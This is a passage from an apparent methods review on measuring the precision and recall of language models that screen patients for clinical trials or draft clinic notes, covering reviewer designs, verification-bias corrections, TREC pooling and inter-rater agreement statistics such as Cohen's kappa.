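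The table compares how much reviewer time they take, assuming 20 minutes to read a chart. It uses the 149 patients from the Alzheimer's study, of whom the model flagged 12 and got five wrong.

| Design | Charts to read | Reviewer time | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output review of flagged patients | 12 | 4 hours | Precision only |
| Output review of every answer | 149 | Up to 50 hours | Precision and recall |
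| Blind labelling | 149 | 50 hours per reviewer | Precision and recall |
| Correction of pre-filled answers | 149 | Up to 50 hours | Precision and recall, if the reviewer really checks every answer |
| Adjudication of disagreements with the model | 5 | Under 2 hours, after someone has labelled all 149 | A revised precision and recall |

Reviewing model output takes little time when the reviewer checks only the patients the model flagged, or reads only the passages the model cites. Reading every chart in full takes as long as blind labelling. Den Hamer and colleagues could calculate recall because their reviewer judged the rejected trials as well as the accepted ones. In routine use, clinicians usually review a much smaller share of the output. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, 31 physicians used an AI tool to help write 7,545 clinic notes over two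 months and evaluated 356 of them, or 4.7%.

People also use "blinded" in a looser sense for output review. *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026) used three blinded physicians, who saw each response but did not know which model had written it or how other judges had marked it. This prevents favouritism towards a particular model, but a persuasive answer can still influence the reviewer. Tam and colleagues also use the word in this looser sense, so their 41 blinded studies did not necessarily use blind labelling.

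Blind labelling produces a reference that is independent of the model and that researchers can reuse for any later model, but it takes a lot of time. *"I Know Where to Look," But Does the LLM?* (2026), a study of software that helps clinicians extract facts from charts, describes labelling a subset of patients by hand as the standard way to validate such tools and as a major bottleneck. Blind labelling is especially wasteful when eligible patients are rare. In the 149-patient example, a reviewer would spend about 46 of the 50 hours on ineligible patients.

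Correcting pre-filled answers produces a complete set of labels and spares the reviewer from starting with an empty form. When there are more than two possible answers, a correction also gives more information than a mark of "wrong". For example, if a model answers "unknown" and the reviewer marks it wrong, the right answer could be either "met" or "not met". However, an unchanged answer can mean either that the reviewer agreed with it or barely looked at it.

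When clinicians check a draft reference, the source of the draft affects how the mistakes they overlook are scored. *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations* (Menz, Scarfo and colleagues, 2026) tested software that records which medicines a patient takes. A pharmacist wrote the reference for each of 100 acted interviews, and a second pharmacist checked it. The second pharmacist flagged 45 of the 2,160 entries, and a third reviewer changed 11 of them. Any mistake the checkers overlooked was the first pharmacist's, and there was no particular reason to expect the software to make the same one. If the model under test had drafted the reference, every mistake the checkers overlooked would have counted as a correct answer.

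Adjudication is efficient when clinicians have each labelled all the cases and only their disagreements need settling. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, a third reviewer had to settle only seven. Adjudicating disagreements between the model and the reference is riskier, because it can raise the model's precision and recall but can't lower them. If the adjudicator sides with the model, one of its errors is removed, and otherwise nothing changes. Cases on which the model and the reference agree are not rechecked, even if both are wrong. The rechecking in the German breast cancer study described earlier had a milder form of this problem. Rechecking a random sample of the agreed cases as well would give an estimate of how many mistakes the model and the reference share.

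### Why recall needs a separate list: AI-written visit notes

Suppose an AI scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the doctor's note, produces a note with 20 statements. A clinician can check them against the recording, and if 18 are right, precision is 90%. To calculate recall, the clinician also needs to know how many things should have been in the note. The note doesn't show this, so someone has to list them separately.

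*Consultation Checklists* (Savkov, Moramarco and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to measure the precision and recall of AI-written consultation notes. A clinician listens to the recording and lists every fact discussed, marking each as critical, non-critical or irrelevant. Other clinicians then compare the AI's note with this checklist. Precision is the share of items in the note that are correct, and recall is the share of checklist items that appear in the note. A ten-minute consultation produced 56 items on average and took about an hour to list, and the clinicians needed a break after four checklists in a row.

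Measured recall depends on who writes the checklist. Two clinicians made checklists for the same ten mock consultations. About 94% of clinician A's items also appeared on clinician B's lists, but only 78% of B's items appeared on A's, because B tended to add more detail. AI notes that contained exactly what A had listed would have 100% recall against A's lists and 78% against B's.

An incomplete checklist can also lower precision if reviewers check the note against the checklist instead of the recording. Three clinicians who had scored notes this way later listened to the recordings and changed about 4% of their marks. On average, 30 out of 35 changes were from incorrect to correct, because the note had been right about something the checklist left out.

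Using the doctor's own note as the reference list saves an hour of work per visit. Lee, Kumar and colleagues (2024) did this in *Ambient AI Scribing Support*, a study of ten conversations for Sporo Health, which sells an AI scribe. They reported a recall of 73.3% and a precision of 78.6% for the company's product, but additional items in the AI's note lowered its precision, apparently even if they were true, and this penalty could be severe. In *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026), AI notes contained 36.9 claims on average and clinicians' notes 19.1. If a claim counted as correct only when it matched one of the clinician's, precision could hardly exceed 52%, however accurate the AI's note was. The same study also reports recall separately for the clinician's claims that the transcript supports, which is sensible because a scribe can't be expected to write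 down something nobody mentioned.

Doctors' notes are also incomplete. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, averaging 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other. In the first collection, just over half of all discrepancies were missing facts. The standard was strict, since a good short note leaves some things out on purpose. Still, an AI scribe that recorded one of those missing facts could be marked down if graded against the doctor's note.

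Without a list of what the notes should contain, a reviewer would miss most of a scribe's mistakes. Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, compared the notes of seven commercial scribes with checked transcripts of eight acted consultations. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, so a reviewer who checked only the statements in the notes would have found only the remaining 16%. Doctors rated 5.3% of the omissions as serious, against 18.8% of the invented statements, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of all serious errors.

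In pre-screening, the patients the model flags correspond to the statements in the note, and the eligible patients it rejects correspond to the omissions. A clinician can check each flagged patient, but has to review the rejected patients to find any eligible ones.

### What a licence establishes

Someone with a medical licence can probably read a chart and understand most eligibility criteria, but the licence doesn't show that they have ever screened patients for a trial, know the disease in question or would give the same answer a month later. The one reviewer den Hamer and colleagues mention would have had to judge criteria for eight cancers and two neuromuscular diseases, and few people specialise in all of them.

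Researchers can design a review so that it needs less specialist knowledge. For *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026), two board-certified oncologists reviewed 225 answers about treatment across 69 cancer types, with 25 reviewed by both. They saw the treatment guideline's answer and an automatic verdict on the model's answer, and decided only whether the verdict was clinically appropriate. They did not re-evaluate the guideline. Pre-screening has no comparable reference answers, so the reviewer's own knowledge matters more.

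The most suitable reviewer isn't always a doctor. Menz and colleagues had pharmacists write and check the medication lists, which is work pharmacists do every day. Similarly, a research nurse who screens patients for lung cancer trials every week may judge those trials' criteria better than a licensed physician from another field.

Experienced clinicians still need training. Savkov and colleagues hired senior clinicians with at least five to ten years of practice as evaluators, but still gave them written instructions and two practice tasks, then had them meet to discuss every disagreement on those tasks. *Judge-dependent safety gains* reports that one adjudication sheet was so unreliable that the researchers excluded it. They could detect the problem because they had several sheets to compare, which isn't possible with a single reviewer.

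A reviewer's instructions can matter more than their credentials. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) searched the notes of three AI scribes for errors and had language models verify the candidates. One model confirmed 9.3% of a sample when instructed to reject any candidate that was reasonably defensible, and 79.0% under a lenient instruction. Two clinicians, one an author and the other independent of the study, then judged a mix of confirmed and rejected candidates without knowing which were which. They upheld 32 of the 33 confirmed errors, but also considered all 13 rejected candidates to be real errors. Those 13 aren't typical, because they came from candidates the models had rated important. Even so, both clinicians evidently applied a looser standard than the strict instruction, and their qualifications did not determine which standard to use. In pre-screening,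 the equivalent instruction would cover matters such as how to treat a gap in the chart.

Tam and colleagues used their review of the 142 studies to develop a framework called QUEST, named after the initials of its five headings. These cover the quality of the information, the model's understanding and reasoning, how it expresses itself, whether its answers could do harm, and how far users trust it. For clinical uses, they recommend six evaluators and at least 130 samples. The evaluators train together, score a small batch, discuss their disagreements and revise the guidelines. They repeat this until they agree well enough, for example with a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.7, and then score the full set. The studies of clinical decision support in the review had a median of two evaluators and 22 samples, well below the recommended numbers.

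The figure of 130 is the 75th percentile of sample sizes in the reviewed studies, not a calculation of how many cases a reliable estimate needs. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) recommends such a calculation for studies that compare systems. For pre-screening, 130 can be far too few. At a prevalence of 7%, 130 patients would include about nine eligible ones, and missing one would lower recall by 11 percentage points. The 146 trials in the study by den Hamer and colleagues pass the QUEST threshold, but they cover only ten patients, and the study used one reviewer, well short of six.

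### The case for reviewing the output

Output review is popular largely because it takes relatively little time and money. At half a minute per criterion, one person could review the 4,135 criteria in the 2023 study in about 34 hours, while six people working independently would need more than 200 hours in total. McKinney and colleagues note that time and money often limit the number of cases in a study, and that journals often expect some human review. A single careful reviewer is much better than none, particularly for an early test of whether an idea works.

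Output review can also cover the model's reasoning, which a comparison of labels can't do. The table for whole trials shows that the model missed 33 eligible trials, but not why. In the review of single criteria, 187 of the 220 wrong exclusions (85%) came from criteria that the model should not have tried to answer because the profile lacked the information. Den Hamer and colleagues concluded that the biggest improvement would come from keeping the model from trying to answer such criteria.

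A reviewer can also catch a right answer that has a wrong explanation. Suppose Ruth were 47, too young for the heart failure trial, but the model rejected her because it mistook a note about her mother's dialysis for one about hers. The rejection would count as correct if only the labels were compared. A reviewer who read the explanation would record the misreading. The same mistake could exclude an eligible patient whose mother was on dialysis.

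McKinney and colleagues point out that free text, such as a summary of why a patient might suit a trial, has no single correct version to compare with, and that people usually score several of its qualities separately. Garcia, Sidulova and Badano (2025) of the FDA add in *Performance Assessment Strategies for Generative AI Applications in Healthcare* that experts can notice risks and subtle errors that automatic measures miss. They also note that expert review is slow and expensive, and that qualified experts vary in their judgements and can be biased.

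A clinician has to read the explanations again for each new model, because each model generates new ones. The trial eligibility labels can be reused, since a patient who was eligible in last year's evaluation still counts as eligible for the test.

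## Estimating recall when only some cases are reviewed

Reviewing only the patients a model flagged gives its precision but not its recall, because any eligible patients it missed are among those it rejected. Reviewing every chart would give both, but at 20 minutes each, 10,000 patient-trial pairs would take more than 3,000 hours. Researchers can instead review some of the rejected cases and estimate how many of the rest were eligible. Most methods for doing this come from cancer screening and search-engine research, where the problem arose long before language models existed.

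### Verification bias

Verification bias distorts accuracy figures when only some of the people tested receive the reference standard, and the test result largely determines which ones. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give the PSA blood test for prostate cancer as a typical case. Doctors recommend a biopsy only to men whose PSA is above a threshold such as 4 ng/ml, so they know little about how many men below it have cancer.

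Cronin and Vickers illustrate the size of the problem with an invented group of 500 people who have a scan for cancer:

| Scan result | Patients | Had a biopsy | Cancers found | Estimated cancers in the whole row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the patients who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%. But three quarters of the patients with an abnormal scan had a biopsy, compared with one in ten of those with a normal scan. The 50 detected cancers therefore represent about 67 in the whole group, and the five missed cancers represent about 50, so recall is about 67/117, or 57%. The same correction raises specificity from 58% to 91%. Precision stays at 67% because it is calculated only from patients with abnormal scans.

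Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It divides each count by the share of its row that went through review:

Recall = (confirmed positives / share of flagged cases reviewed) / (confirmed positives / share of flagged cases reviewed + misses found / share of rejected cases reviewed)

For the scan, that is (50/0.75) / (50/0.75 + 5/0.10).

The correction assumes that, among people with the same test result, those who were checked are like those who were not. A doctor who reopens a few rejected charts because she remembers those patients as good candidates breaks this assumption. Her sample will contain too many eligible patients, and the corrected recall will be too low. According to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, precision stays unbiased if only the test result determines who gets checked, but not if other information about the patient plays a part. In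 the Alzheimer's study, the comparison with the human screener covered only patients the model had scored 1 or higher, so the model's output also determined which cases were included.

*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) recommends checking a random share of the people who test negative, which satisfies the assumption behind the correction by design. The paper's data came from a prostate cancer study that did not do this. The study gave 403 men three screening tests and advised a biopsy if any was positive. Of the 221 men who were negative on all three, only one had a biopsy, because separate software had spotted a lesion on his scan. The correction then had to estimate the results of the other 220 from one untypical man. Day and colleagues prefer multiple imputation, which uses a statistical model to fill in the missing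 biopsy results many times over and can take other facts about each patient into account. However, it relies on much the same assumption and cannot make up for the missing biopsies.

### When the sample contains no eligible patients

Suppose a model checks 10,000 patient-trial pairs and flags 100, and a clinician confirms 71 of them, so precision is 71%. The clinician then reads a random 150 of the 9,900 rejected pairs and finds no eligible patients. The Begg and Greenes formula gives a recall of 100%, because it scales up the number of misses in the sample, which is zero.

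The rule of three gives a more cautious answer. If an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, a 95% confidence interval for its true rate runs from 0 to 3/*n*. *Missing data as data* credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. For a random sample of 150 rejected pairs with no eligible ones, the upper limit is 2%, because if 2% of the rejected pairs were eligible, such a sample would occur only about 5% of the time (0.98¹⁵⁰). The sample is therefore hard to reconcile with a rate above 2% but doesn't rule out one just below it.

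Two percent of 9,900 is 198 missed pairs, so recall could be anywhere from 71/(71 + 198), or 0.26, to 1. The table repeats the calculation for larger samples, again assuming that the clinician finds nobody eligible and takes 20 minutes per pair.

| Rejected pairs reviewed | Most misses consistent with the sample | Lowest recall | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 198 | 0.26 | 50 hours |
| 500 | 59 | 0.54 | 167 hours |
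| 1,000 | 30 | 0.71 | 333 hours |
| 3,000 | 10 | 0.88 | 1,000 hours |

The last row is slightly pessimistic because it does not account for the sample of 3,000 being nearly a third of all the rejected pairs. Accounting for this gives at most 8 misses and a recall of at least 0.90.

If the reviewer judged just one patient in the sample of 150 eligible, the corrected recall would fall from 1 to 0.52, because that patient would represent 66 pairs (9,900/150). The estimate would fall this far even if the reviewer had made a mistake about that patient. Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in their scan example. With 40 normal scans followed up by biopsy, the corrected recall is 100% if no cancers turn up, 87% if one does and 77% if two do.

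They also found this instability in published research. A 2004 study of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer reported a corrected recall of 100%. It gave the reference examination to 122 of its 435 participants and found no missed cases. One missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%. By contrast, a 2002 study of a heart scan in 14,273 patients found 32 missed cases. Its corrected recall was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 missed cases or 62% with 40.

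The precision of a recall estimate depends more on the number of misses found than on the size of the study. Cronin and Vickers simulated a screening programme of 5,000 people in which 10% got the reference standard, mostly those with high test results. The test's true area under the curve was 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In five runs on the same data, the estimate corrected for unchecked people ranged from 0.55 to 0.85. They estimated that the 5,000-person study was about as precise as a study of 100 people who all got the reference standard.

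Pre-screening has the same difficulty, because few of the many patients a good model rejects are eligible. Oversampling the borderline rejections would find misses faster, and the correction still works if each case is weighted by the inverse of its own chance of review. But oversampling does little to raise the lower limit on recall. If the clinician read all 400 borderline rejections and a random 150 of the other 9,500, the model could still have missed 2% of those 9,500, or 190 patients.

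Removing definite failures narrows the estimate more. Suppose 8,000 of the 9,900 rejected pairs break an age, sex or diagnosis limit that a database can check, leaving 1,900 in doubt. If a random 150 of these contain nobody eligible, there are probably at most about 38 misses, which puts recall at 0.65 or higher for the same 50 hours of reading. This depends on the database being right about the 8,000, because an eligible patient with a wrongly entered diagnosis would be excluded without anyone noticing.

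The rule also requires the reviewed pairs to be a random sample of individual pairs. Checking ten rejections for each of 15 patients would save reading time, since reviewers could use each chart for ten trials. But a model that misread a patient's kidney function might wrongly reject her from several of those trials, so the 150 pairs would provide less information than 150 drawn separately.

### Pooled judgements in the TREC Clinical Trials tracks

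TREC, a series of search-engine competitions, uses the competing systems' results to select which documents to review. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the method, called pooling. Each system ranks documents for a query. The organisers combine the top results from many systems into one pool and remove duplicates, and human assessors judge every document in it. Documents outside the pool count as not relevant, on the reasoning that if enough good and varied systems contribute, few relevant documents will be missing from the pool.

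Roberts, Demner-Fushman and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of invented patients for the 2022 Clinical Trials track, in the style of a hospital admission note (*Overview of the TREC 2022 Clinical Trials Track*). Systems searched about 375,580 trials from ClinicalTrials.gov for each patient. Eleven teams submitted 41 sets of results, and the organisers pooled the top 40 trials per patient from each set. Assessors judged 35,394 patient-trial pairs, about 700 per patient. The assessors were physicians enrolled as graduate students, indexers from the US National Library of Medicine, and other biomedical experts.

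The assessors labelled 11% of the pairs eligible. They labelled another 9% "excluded", meaning the patient had the right condition but failed the criteria, and the rest not relevant. (The overview's three counts add up to 83 more than its total. *Effective Matching of Patients to Clinical Trials* (2023) gives counts that add up, with 3,939 eligible pairs.) Assessors ignored a trial's location and whether it was still recruiting, so a patient could be "eligible" for a trial that had finished years earlier.

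Unlike reviewing one system's output, pooling lets assessors see some of each system's misses, because the pool includes trials that one system ranked low but another ranked high. Reviewing the pool still takes a lot of work. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) reports that judging a typical TREC track takes six contractors two to four weeks.

Nobody sampled the pairs outside the pool. Fifty patients and 375,580 trials make 18.8 million pairs, of which the assessors judged about 0.2%. If one in 10,000 of the unjudged pairs were eligible, there would be almost 1,900 more eligible pairs, nearly half the number already known. A system that found 90% of the known eligible pairs and none of the others would then have a true recall of about 0.61. To rule out a rate of one in 10,000 by the rule of three, assessors would have to read 30,000 random unjudged pairs and find none eligible,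 which would nearly double their work. The true rate may well be much lower, since most of these trials concern diseases the patient doesn't have.

The track's organisers mostly avoided the problem by choosing measures such as the share of eligible trials among a system's first ten results, since assessors had judged all of those for every competing system. The organisers also cut the number of patients from 75 in 2021 to 50 to allow deeper pools.

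### Searching only the judged trials

Researchers who use the TREC labels to measure recall must decide how to handle unjudged trials. The developers of TrialGPT searched only trials that assessors had judged for at least one patient, which left 26,581 for the 2022 track. *Matching patients to clinical trials with large language models* explains that an eligible trial outside that set would count as irrelevant if the system retrieved it. It adds that 26,581 is a realistic number to search, because no single country has more than about 23,000 active trials.

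Within these restricted collections, TrialGPT found at least 90% of the relevant trials by selecting 5.5% of the collection on average. The first reason for the restriction is sound, but relevant trials can still be unlabelled. Assessors judged about 700 trials for each patient. The other 25,900 or so are in the collection only because some system ranked them highly for a different patient, and any that also suit this patient are unlabelled. The restricted search is also easier than a search of the full registry, which has 14 times as many trials.

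*TrialMatchAI* (2025) reports over 90% recall from 3% of a collection of just over 26,000 trials. This figure is roughly comparable to TrialGPT's, but not to the recall of a system that searched all 375,580 trials.

In one analysis, *TrialJev* restricts the ranking further, to trials that assessors had labelled eligible or excluded for the patient. On average 59% of these were eligible, so a random order would put about six eligible trials in the first ten. The trained models put more than nine there. *TrialJev* warns against extrapolating these scores to searches that include irrelevant trials.

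### Systems that did not contribute to the pool

A system that was not in the competition may find eligible trials that none of the competitors ranked highly. The standard scoring then counts these trials as errors, which lowers the system's precision, and leaves them out of the recall calculation for every system.

Voorhees and colleagues tested how much this matters for TREC-8, a collection from 1999 with 50 queries and about 525,000 documents, mostly news articles. They ran three neural search models, which did not exist when the collection was built, and two keyword-based ones. Assessors judged 3,842 previously unjudged documents that these systems and some older unpooled ones had found. Only 158, or 4%, were relevant. Voorhees and colleagues then ranked 134 sets of results using the old judgements and again using the enlarged set. The two rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's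 tau (a measure of agreement between rankings, where 1 is perfect) above 0.99.

This is good evidence that old pools can rank new systems fairly, but the TREC-8 pools were unusually thorough. They included the top 100 documents from each of 71 sets of results, and assessors judged more than 1,700 documents per query, compared with about 700 per patient in the 2022 trials track. Thirteen of the submitted sets of results also came from manual searches, which contributed most of the relevant documents that only one team had found. Voorhees and colleagues caution that pooling can produce reliable collections only if the budget grows with the size of the collection. *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types* (2020) notes earlier findings that pools too small for their collection can favour systems that retrieve documents containing the words of the query's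 title.

A more recent test gave mixed results. Nelson, Bhathena and colleagues (2026), in *Incremental Pooled LLM Evaluation for Cost-Effective Retrieval Model Selection*, compared 11 search systems from six families on four collections, using a language model to judge relevance. For each family in turn, they removed from the pool the documents that only that family had found and counted them as not relevant. On a collection of general questions, no pair of systems changed places in the ranking. On TREC-COVID, a collection of research papers about the pandemic, ten pairs did, and one family's score fell by as much as 0.055 on a scale from 0 to 1. TREC-COVID is the closest of the four to trial matching, though not very close.

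No general threshold shows whether a pool is deep enough. *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic* (2021), the overview of TREC-COVID, states that the only way to learn whether a pool is too shallow is to judge more documents. It suggests counting the unjudged documents each system returned. If the counts are small and similar, comparisons between the systems are mostly stable. If one system has many more, researchers should use measures designed for incomplete judgements or require a larger difference in scores before calling one system better. Nelson and colleagues go further and judge every new document each time a system joins the comparison, which is affordable when the judge is a language model but much less so when it is a clinician.

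Measured recall can depend heavily on the labels, as it did for the SatIR system described earlier. SatIR turns eligibility criteria into logical formulas instead of comparing the wording of notes and trials, and it did not contribute to the 2022 pool. Zhou and colleagues tested it on a subset of 2,658 trials from the track. When the task was to find trials that treat the patient's main complaint, its recall was 0.445 with the official TREC labels and 0.804 with labels from GPT-5. TrialGPT's search method had recall of 0.139 and 0.247 on the same two sets of labels. SatIR scored higher with both, so the ranking looks reliable, but a system that finds 45% of the relevant trials is very different from one that finds 80%.

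Part of the gap arises because GPT-5 judged whether a trial suited the specific goal of the search, while the TREC assessors judged eligibility for any reason. The GPT-5 labels also cover only trials that at least one of the three compared systems retrieved, so an eligible trial that all three missed doesn't lower any system's measured recall.

This kind of recall favours whichever system finds the most. On an older collection of 59 invented patients, SatIR's recall for the same task was 94%. The published averages imply that the compared methods found 205 suitable trials between them, of which SatIR found 192. SatIR's score would probably have been high even if every method had missed many suitable trials.

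### Rejected cases hidden among the accepted ones

Reviewers can also check a sample of rejected cases in the same sitting as the accepted ones, without knowing which are which. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) used this method to find the mental health conversations in HealthBench, OpenAI's set of 5,000 health conversations for testing chatbots, which has no labels for medical specialty. The task is much like screening for eligible patients, though mental health conversations made up 12% of the final count and eligible patients are usually rarer.

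Claude Opus 4.8 screened all 5,000 conversations and rejected 4,359. Three licensed clinicians (a doctor, a social worker and a counsellor) then reviewed the remaining 641, mixed in random order with 150 of the rejected conversations. The clinicians could not see the model's labels, and a conversation was included if at least two voted for it. Flathers and colleagues' rule was to search again if the clinicians included more than 5% of the 150 rejected conversations.

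| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates reviewed | 641 | 81 |
| Candidates included | 587 | 14 |
| Hidden rejections reviewed | 150 | 25 |
| Hidden rejections included | 9 (6%) | 1 (4%) |

The nine inclusions triggered the second search. Flathers and colleagues studied what the first screen had missed, such as overdoses and physical complaints from people who also said they were anxious. They wrote new instructions to catch such cases and had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, apply them to the 4,209 rejections that nobody had reviewed. This produced the 81 candidates in the second column. One inclusion among 25 new hidden rejections (4%) was below the 5% limit, so the search ended with 610 conversations.

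The hidden rejections make it possible to estimate recall. Nine of the 150 were misses, or 6%, which implies about 262 missed conversations among all 4,359 rejections. The first screen therefore found 587 of roughly 849, a recall of 0.69. Because nine is a small count, the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 3% to 11%, which puts recall between 0.55 and 0.82. Without the hidden rejections, the only available figure would have been the precision of 92% (587 of 641).

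The second search found 14 relevant conversations among the 4,209, although the 6% miss rate from the first round implied about 250. Flathers and colleagues acknowledge that roughly 6% of the excluded conversations may still have mental health content by a liberal standard, and that the second search was aimed at the clearer misses. If 6% do, the recall of the final set is still only about 0.7. The missing conversations are probably mostly borderline, and leaving them out of a chatbot test does less harm than failing to tell eligible patients about a trial.

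The second round's 4% is also weak evidence of improvement. With 25 hidden rejections, a round passes the 5% rule only if it has at most one inclusion. If the true miss rate had stayed at 6%, the round would still have passed about 55% of the time.

A 5% limit on the miss rate can also allow low recall, because it applies to the large rejected group. Here it would have allowed about 218 missed conversations, a recall of 0.73. In the example of 10,000 patient-trial pairs, it would allow 495 missed pairs when only 71 were found, a recall of 0.13. A pre-screening study that borrowed the design would do better to set a minimum recall instead. To show a recall of at least 0.8 in that example, reviewers would have to read about 1,700 rejected pairs and find no eligible patients.

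## Disagreement between clinicians

Whether a patient counts as eligible can depend on which clinician reads the chart. In the example of 150 rechecked rejections, a single verdict nearly halved the model's estimated recall, and a second clinician might have rejected that patient. To find out how often clinicians disagree, researchers have two or more of them judge the same cases separately and measure how well their answers match.

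### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Suppose two clinicians, A and B, screen the same 100 patients for a trial without seeing each other's answers:

| | B: eligible | B: ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| A: eligible | 2 | 2 |
| A: ineligible | 2 | 94 |

Percentage agreement is the share of cases on which both clinicians gave the same answer, here (2 + 94)/100, or 96%. Two people who reject nearly everybody will agree most of the time even if they choose at random, so Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance. Each clinician accepted 4% of the patients. If they had picked those patients at random, they would both have accepted the same patient 0.16% of the time (0.04 × 0.04) and both rejected the same patient 92.16% of the time (0.96 × 0.96), so chance agreement is 92.32%.

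Kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.96 − 0.9232) / (1 − 0.9232) = 0.48

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance, so these two clinicians got about halfway.

Suppose a researcher treats A's answers as the reference and scores B as if B were a model. B flagged four patients and A accepted two of them, so B's precision is 0.5. A accepted four patients and B found two of them, so B's recall is also 0.5. F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), is 0.5 as well. A model with these scores would look poor, although B agreed with A on 96 of the 100 patients.

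The scores are low because eligible patients are rare. The 94 patients whom both clinicians rejected account for nearly all the agreement, and many of them were probably easy to reject. Precision and recall depend only on the six patients whom at least one clinician accepted, and the clinicians agreed on two of those. If half the patients had been eligible and the clinicians had split on four (48 accepted by both, 48 rejected by both), agreement would again be 96%, but kappa would be 0.92 and F1 0.96.

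F1 also equals 2*a*/(2*a* + *b* + *c*), where *a* is the number of cases both clinicians accepted, and *b* and *c* are the numbers only one or the other accepted. Swapping A and B swaps precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 can measure agreement between two clinicians without making either the reference. Statisticians call this positive agreement. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, a guide for researchers, recommends looking at each category separately because agreement on negative results dominates the overall figure when a condition is rare. In its example, two obstetricians classify 20 recordings of babies' heartbeats and agree on 17, six abnormal and 11 normal. Overall agreement is 85% and positive agreement is 12/15, or 80%. The two figures are close because abnormal recordings were common.

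Hripcsak and Rothschild showed in 2005 that kappa approaches F1 as the number of cases both raters reject grows, and *F-measure* (2025) demonstrates this with a short program. If A and B both rejected another 900 patients, their agreement would rise to 99.6% and kappa from 0.48 to 0.50, while F1 would stay at 0.5. F1 is therefore useful when nobody can count the joint rejections. For instance, when two doctors search a registry for trials that suit one patient, it is unclear how many trials they considered and rejected.

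A single agreement figure can also hide a difference in strictness. Suppose all four splits went the same way, so that A accepted six patients and B only two. Agreement would still be 96%, F1 0.5 and kappa 0.48. But B scored against A would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 33%, and A scored against B would have a precision of 33% and a recall of 100%. Di Eugenio and Glass, in *The Kappa Statistic*, discuss how kappa depends on prevalence and this kind of bias between raters, which they say researchers in language processing had largely neglected. Publishing all four counts lets readers see the difference in strictness.

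### Agreement in pre-screening studies

*AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer* reports a kappa of 0.83 between oncologists in the PANCR-AI study, which covered 85 patients with advanced pancreatic cancer at a centre in Nancy, France. Researchers paired each patient with the pancreatic cancer trials that were open when the hospital's tumour board discussed the case, which gave 341 patient-trial pairs across 12 trials. Two oncologists who had not treated the patient read the tumour board's report and judged each pair without seeing each other's answers. A third oncologist settled disagreements.

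Several features of the study made agreement easier. The researchers removed criteria about life expectancy, biological samples, contraception and consent, because the reports did not cover them. They also fixed a rule for missing information, which always counted in the patient's favour. And eligible pairs were common. The published sensitivity and specificity imply that about 180 of the 341 pairs, or 53%, were eligible. (The results table seems to have its false-positive and false-negative columns swapped, since the reported percentages only work the other way round.)

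The same oncologists would probably get a lower kappa in a study where few patients are eligible. Suppose two reviewers each misjudge 4.5% of cases, independently of each other, so that they agree on about 91% of cases. If half the patients are eligible, kappa is 0.83. If 7% are eligible, as in the Alzheimer's study, kappa is 0.56, even though the reviewers are equally accurate in both cases.

It is also unclear which judgements the kappa of 0.83 describes. The study reports that only seven cases needed the third oncologist, but seven disagreements among 341 pairs would give a kappa of about 0.96. The confidence interval, 0.81 to 0.84, is too narrow for 341 pairs. It is about right for judgements on single criteria, of which the published trial details imply roughly 5,100. If the kappa refers to single criteria, the two oncologists probably disagreed on a few hundred of them. Many of those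 disagreements may not have changed the decision about the whole trial, because one other failed criterion is enough to exclude a patient.

The Alzheimer's study had lower agreement. The trial's own screener and the research team's reference agreed that four patients were eligible and 43 were ineligible, and differed on eight of the 55 patients they both assessed. That gives 85% agreement, a kappa of 0.43 and an F1 of 0.5. Two equally careful reviewers would probably agree more often, because this study compared a busy screener with a more careful process.

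A fixed rule for missing information can prevent reviewers from disagreeing about how to treat it. In 2018 the organisers of n2c2, a competition for software that reads medical records, asked teams to judge whether patients met 13 eligibility criteria. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records*, which describes one of the entries, explains that all but two criteria counted as unmet if the record lacked evidence for them (the closed-world assumption), so a patient without a blood sugar result failed the blood sugar criterion. The other two, speaking English and being able to make one's own medical decisions, counted as met unless the record showed otherwise. Reviewers who follow such a rule still don't know what a missing test would have shown.

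### One reviewer, a majority vote or a panel

With a single reviewer, that person's answer is the reference, and researchers can't measure disagreement. With three, they can use the majority answer. If each reviewer is right 90% of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 97% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). The gain is smaller if reviewers tend to make the same mistakes, for example because the chart is misleading.

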